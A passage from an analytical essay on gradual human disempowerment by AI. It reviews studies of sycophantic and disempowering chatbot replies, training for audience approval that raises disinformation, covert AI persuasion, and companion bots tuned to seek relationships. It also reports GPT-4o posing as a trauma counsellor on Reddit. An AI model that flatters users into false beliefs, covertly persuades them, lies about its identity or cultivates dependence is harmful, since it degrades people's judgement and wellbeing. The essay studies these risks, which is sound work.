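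Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer on AI who strongly supports the paper, divides the problem into two phases. In Phase 1, people have to solve alignment and prevent catastrophic misuse. In Phase 2, they have to keep effective control of a world in which AI is better than they are at nearly everything. He regards gradual disempowerment as the default outcome of Phase 2 and thinks the case for it is stronger than the paper makes it. He also rejects the assumption that whoever owns an AI controls it, arguing that owners who let their AIs act on their own will outcompete owners who supervise theirs.

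The division usefully separates building an AI that obeys (Phase 1) from living in an economy full of such AIs (Phase 2). But Greenblatt expects the AI from Phase 1 to help people through Phase 2, and the division doesn't show that he is wrong. Mowshowitz's case against Greenblatt's view is mainly about competition. He argues that if people can't agree to pause the development of AI, they will find it even harder to agree on limits to its use.

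Davidson accepts that all humans could lose power even after technical alignment succeeds, but he guesses that this is about ten times less likely than either extreme power concentration or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI. He based the estimate on a couple of days' thought. One of the paper's defenders complained that his standard was too high, since a risk can deserve attention without being as likely as the worst ones. A commenter on the original paper put the chance of something like gradual disempowerment or extreme power concentration at around 40%, but that figure combines two outcomes that Davidson treats separately.

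If addictive products captured most of the public while a few owners and officials kept control, Davidson would count this as power concentration, which he considers one of the likelier dangers. His low estimate applies only to futures in which those few also lose control.

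## What the evidence shows on the points in dispute

Much of the dispute concerns a future economy, but both sides also make claims about how people and companies behave now. They disagree about whether users reward AI that weakens their judgement, how easily AI can override that judgement, and whether people fix such problems once they see the harm. Researchers have gathered evidence on all three questions, most of it since late 2025.

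### Whether users reward AI that weakens their judgement

The largest study of real conversations is *Who's in Charge?*, which Mrinank Sharma, Miles McCain, Raymond Douglas and David Duvenaud published in January 2026. Douglas and Duvenaud also co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*. Sharma and McCain were at Anthropic, whose chatbot the study covers.

The authors call a person situationally disempowered to the extent that their beliefs are inaccurate, or their judgements or actions depart from their own values. Their example is someone deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. An AI assistant could convince this person that the forest is only scrubland, pressure them into putting economic needs first, or draft a public comment that misstates their position. Losing a skill does not count by itself, so someone who forgets how to navigate by the stars but has GPS is no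 more disempowered in this sense.

A transcript rarely shows what a person values, so the researchers mostly measured the potential for harm. They had Claude models rate this potential as none, mild, moderate or severe in 1.5 million Claude.ai conversations from 12 to 19 December 2025. The models found severe potential to distort the user's view of reality, for example by confirming a delusion about a government plot, in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. They found moderate or severe potential of any kind in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in under 1% of those about software, which made up about 40% of use. Signs of actual harm were rarer, with users adopting distorted beliefs in about 0.048% of conversations and acting against their own values in 0.018%.

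These figures are rough. More than 95% of the classifier's ratings fell within one level of a human's rating, but that is a loose standard on a four-level scale. The authors think they probably undercounted actual harm, since people may recognise it only later, or never. But with events this rare, even a low rate of false alarms could inflate the figures.

Sharma and colleagues also examined a separate sample of over 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for harm received a higher share of thumbs up than average. Where harm seemed to have happened, users who had adopted false beliefs still gave more approval than average, while users whose judgements or actions had gone against their values gave much less and often expressed regret. People who have come to believe something false usually don't know it, so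 this harm can't be detected from their ratings.

Users rated whole conversations, and nobody knows how they would have rated a franker reply, so the ratings don't prove that users want to be misled. Someone in distress might have been grateful for the comfort and overlooked the bad advice.

In the same sample, moderate or severe potential for harm became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, with a sharp rise around June, though it stayed below 10%. A shift towards personal topics cannot explain the whole increase, because the rate also rose within the riskiest topics. Anthropic released new models at about that time, but the rate rose over several months. Users may have become more willing to confide in Claude. Or people may have sent fewer complaints about ordinary mistakes as the models made fewer of them, which would make troubled conversations a larger share of the sample. The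 study could not separate these explanations.

For Christiano's mechanism, the important question is whether training turns users' approval into AI behaviour. Developers often train a preference model, which predicts how people would rate a reply, and then train the assistant to score well on it. Sharma and colleagues tested one such model on 360 artificial conversations that they had selected to invite disempowering replies. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote 32 replies to each, and the preference model picked its favourite from a set of N:

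chosen reply = the reply with the highest predicted rating among N

The share of disempowering replies among the chosen ones barely changed as N increased. A larger N means stronger optimisation, so the share would have risen if the preference model favoured such replies. Anthropic had trained this model to reward honesty and harmlessness as well as helpfulness. It did not amplify the tendency in the raw ratings, but it did not remove the harmful replies either. The test was noisy because the AI grader sometimes gave similar replies different labels.

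In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) found worse results from training on popularity alone. They trained two small language models, Qwen and Llama, to write sales pitches, campaign messages and social media posts to win over an audience. GPT-4o-mini simulated 20 audience members with different personalities, who chose between pairs of messages, and the researchers trained the models on the winning messages. They then checked for five kinds of harmful content, such as disinformation in posts, and found increases in nine of the ten combinations of model and harm.

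With the training method that worked better on average, Qwen's posts won about 57.5% of contests against the untrained version's, while the share containing disinformation rose from 1.7% to 4.8%. Llama's posts also became more popular, but the share containing disinformation fell from 7.8% to 5.5%. Qwen's sales pitches became more misleading with almost no gain in sales. Popularity and dishonesty often rose together, but either could rise with little or no increase in the other. Real people preferred the trained Llama's sales pitches in 56% of 925 comparisons, which suggests that the simulated customers were reasonably lifelike. El and Zou did not test the posts on real people, although the largest increase in disinformation occurred there.

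It is also unclear how much of AI flattery comes from users' preferences. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) challenges the usual explanation that models learn to flatter because human raters reward it, which it says researchers have often repeated without testing. If flattery has another source, developers might be able to remove it without making their products less popular.

None of these studies measured captured attention. Sharma and colleagues did not record time spent or return visits, and neither can be inferred from harm, since a user can pick up a delusion in ten minutes or chat harmlessly for hours. They also write that the process Kulveit and his co-authors describe could happen with or without much situational disempowerment. People with sound judgement could lose influence because the economy no longer needed them, but people with badly distorted views of their partners could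 go on voting much as before.

### Whether AI can override people's judgement

AI can now change people's minds in conversation better than skilled humans can. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, exchanged messages with a human or an AI for about 14 minutes without being told which, and then rated it again. The table gives the average shift compared with people who had chatted about something non-political.

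| Persuader | Shift in points |
|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 8.3 |
| Returning debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI | about 13 |

The debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and they chose the topics. The coaching let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place. In the fourth experiment, participants could donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. AI increased the average donation by about 21p, while canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity increased it by about 7p.

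The AI's advantage seems to come from how much information it supplies. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers held the AI to roughly human length and speed, it was only as persuasive as the coached debaters. This makes it look more like a very well-prepared advocate than a superstimulus. But participants could barely tell true claims from false ones, and both kinds were about equally associated with persuasion, so an AI could mislead people with a large number of false claims without exploiting any special weakness in them.

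In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had AI argue for or against conspiracy theories with 3,996 Americans who were unsure about them. The AI could substantially raise or lower their belief, and a later correction reversed the increase. Participants trusted AI more after it had argued for the conspiracy.

Most of the effect that Hackenburg and colleagues found also faded. When they surveyed participants again in September 2026, usually about ten months after the conversation, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable, and neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation. The researchers don't know whether repeated conversations would maintain or increase the effect.

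Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested AI persuasion in conditions closer to everyday use. They randomly assigned 3,160 people to use an ordinary chatbot, a chatbot that covertly argued against the user's view of an economic policy whenever the subject came up, or an ordinary chatbot followed by a single, openly persuasive conversation. Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, or about 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question about the policy. The single open conversation moved them by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 points. Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracy, because a chatbot cannot force its users to sit through a debate.

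Their result is good evidence against the idea that a chatbot can change its users' politics without their noticing. It doesn't show whether people resisted the covert arguments or rarely talked about economic policy. It is also weak evidence about flattery, because this chatbot argued against what people already believed. In the Claude conversations, users most often came to a distorted view of reality by looking for confirmation of a belief and getting it from the AI.

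There is little evidence about AI persuasion outside of experiments. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, argues that if every political campaign and intelligence agency had access to superhuman persuasion, its effects should be visible by now, and he finds no sign of them. Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, an article for the research group Forethought, reaches a similar view and guesses that AI's overall persuasive ability is between that of an average person and an average professional. But Linch also describes a covert experiment in which Zurich researchers used GPT-4o to argue with people on a Reddit forum for changing minds. Their accounts seem to have done better than about 98% of the forum's users, and the AI sometimes lied about who it was, for instance by posing as a trauma counsellor. However, the forum's users wanted their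 views challenged, so the result may not apply to people who have not asked for an argument.

Companion chatbots don't have to win over reluctant listeners, because their users want the conversation. In the largest trial of this kind, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, had 2,028 British adults talk to an AI for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. They adjusted how strongly it sought a relationship by adding a fixed vector, v, to its internal activations:

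new activation = old activation + λ × v

Each participant talked to one of five versions of the AI. The version at λ = +1 was warm and talked about its supposed feelings and experiences, while the one at λ = −1 was cold and formal.

In the first session, participants rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging than the relationship-avoiding ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth, the gap had shrunk to 4 points. As the weeks went on, participants felt less understood but became sadder about conversations ending, especially with the relationship-seeking versions. Kirk and colleagues describe this as wanting something more while liking it less, a pattern psychologists also see in addiction. Four weeks of use brought no discernible benefit to participants' psychological or social health.

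This is some of the best evidence for the worry about superstimuli, though the effects were modest. Much of the rise in sadness came in the final week, when participants were about to lose daily access. Ten minutes a day is also light use compared with the habits people worry about. The AI was most appealing at moderate warmth, whereas Tinbergen's chicks preferred an exaggerated bill, but a company could find that level fairly easily with A/B tests. First-session ratings would mislead the company about how much people will like the product later, though this might not matter to a company that only wants them to come back.

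A smaller trial, reported in *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), had more reassuring results. Every day for 21 days, 183 people either chatted with an AI companion or played word games. The companion had no overall effect on loneliness or human relationships, and four weeks later the word games had proved more habit-forming than the companion.

Even a small effect on individuals could matter if it pushed everyone in the same direction. The covert chatbot argued against each user's own view, so its effects would partly cancel out across a population. If a company instead used one to push all voters towards the same side, a shift of 1 point could decide a close vote, but somebody would have chosen that side. Hackenburg and colleagues think power could go to whoever can most readily use the most persuasive systems, or to the firms that supply them. Davidson would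 count either outcome as power concentration. But Hackenburg and colleagues add that cheap persuasion could also help small charities and grassroots activists compete with richer rivals. None of the experiments tested whether persuasion can leave a whole society with nobody in control.

### Whether people correct course once harm shows

The Claude study partly supports Davidson's claim that people exploited by AI will do visibly badly. In one group of about 50 conversations, users had adopted conspiracy theories or other distorted beliefs and appeared to act on them. The consequences, which friends and relatives could presumably see, included lost money, damaged relationships, legal trouble and isolation. But most of these users kept their beliefs. In another group of about 50, users had sent messages that the AI drafted for them, and many regretted it immediately. People seem to correct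 themselves quickly when an AI makes them act out of character, but much less reliably when it changes their beliefs.

Warnings can offer some protection against AI political persuasion, as the title of *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) indicates. In its studies, randomly chosen participants received a general warning before an AI tried to change their views, and in one study some were also told about that AI's motives. According to Hackenburg and colleagues, earlier research found that simply labelling a message as AI-generated did not make it less persuasive. This may be because a label doesn't tell readers that the message is trying to change their minds.

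Companies have corrected some faults too. In 2025 OpenAI noticed that an update to GPT-4o flattered users too much and withdrew it, which favours the sceptics. *We Need Large Language Models Optimized For Our Well-Being* (2026) argues that such flattery is a predictable result of training on short-term approval and so will probably return. The later protests against retiring GPT-4o altogether support some of that pessimism. A company can remove irritating flattery without much resistance, but users who are attached to a model have a reason to oppose the correction.

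The experiments on conspiracy theories offer the sceptics better evidence. Costello and colleagues found that instructing an AI to give only accurate information made it far less effective at promoting conspiracies. One leading model, GPT-5.2, almost entirely refused to promote them. Developers can therefore limit this kind of harm with little effort, at least where someone can check the facts, but there is no equally simple check for whether an AI companion is too charming.

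Companionship seems to be moving in the other direction. Kirk and colleagues used GPT-4.1 to rate 100 leading models for relationship-seeking behaviour towards the user on a ten-point scale. Scores rose by almost one point a year between 2023 and 2025. A third of the British adults they surveyed had used AI for company or emotional support in the previous year, and 68% of those had used general-purpose systems such as ChatGPT. This suggests that regulating specialised companion apps would miss most of this use.

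The trend could reflect what users like, what companies want or both. In *Harmful Traits of AI Companions*, Knox, Bradford and colleagues (2025) list commercial incentives and training for engagement among the likely causes of harmful companions. They note that the developers of XiaoIce, a chatbot with millions of users, explicitly optimised it for engagement, but they present the link to harm as a hypothesis for others to test.

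Governments and courts have been slower. Knox and colleagues wrote in November 2025 that existing law struggled to deal with harms from AI companions. By then Meta's internal rules had allowed its chatbots to have "romantic or sensual" conversations with children, and xAI had released a sexually explicit companion in an app reportedly rated for ages 12 and up. According to Kirk and colleagues, lawsuits by the families of young users who died did lead to urgent changes in safeguards. This only partly supports the sceptics, because the changes came after people had died and depended on harms that a court could examine. A gradual loss of interest in other people would be much harder to bring to court.

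The dispute over self-limiting capture depends on how quickly people become captured compared with how quickly they escape, and none of these cases shows that. The cases also come from a period when companies and governments still depend on people. Kulveit and his co-authors expect correction to work tolerably well under those conditions, so its successes so far are at most weak evidence against their argument.
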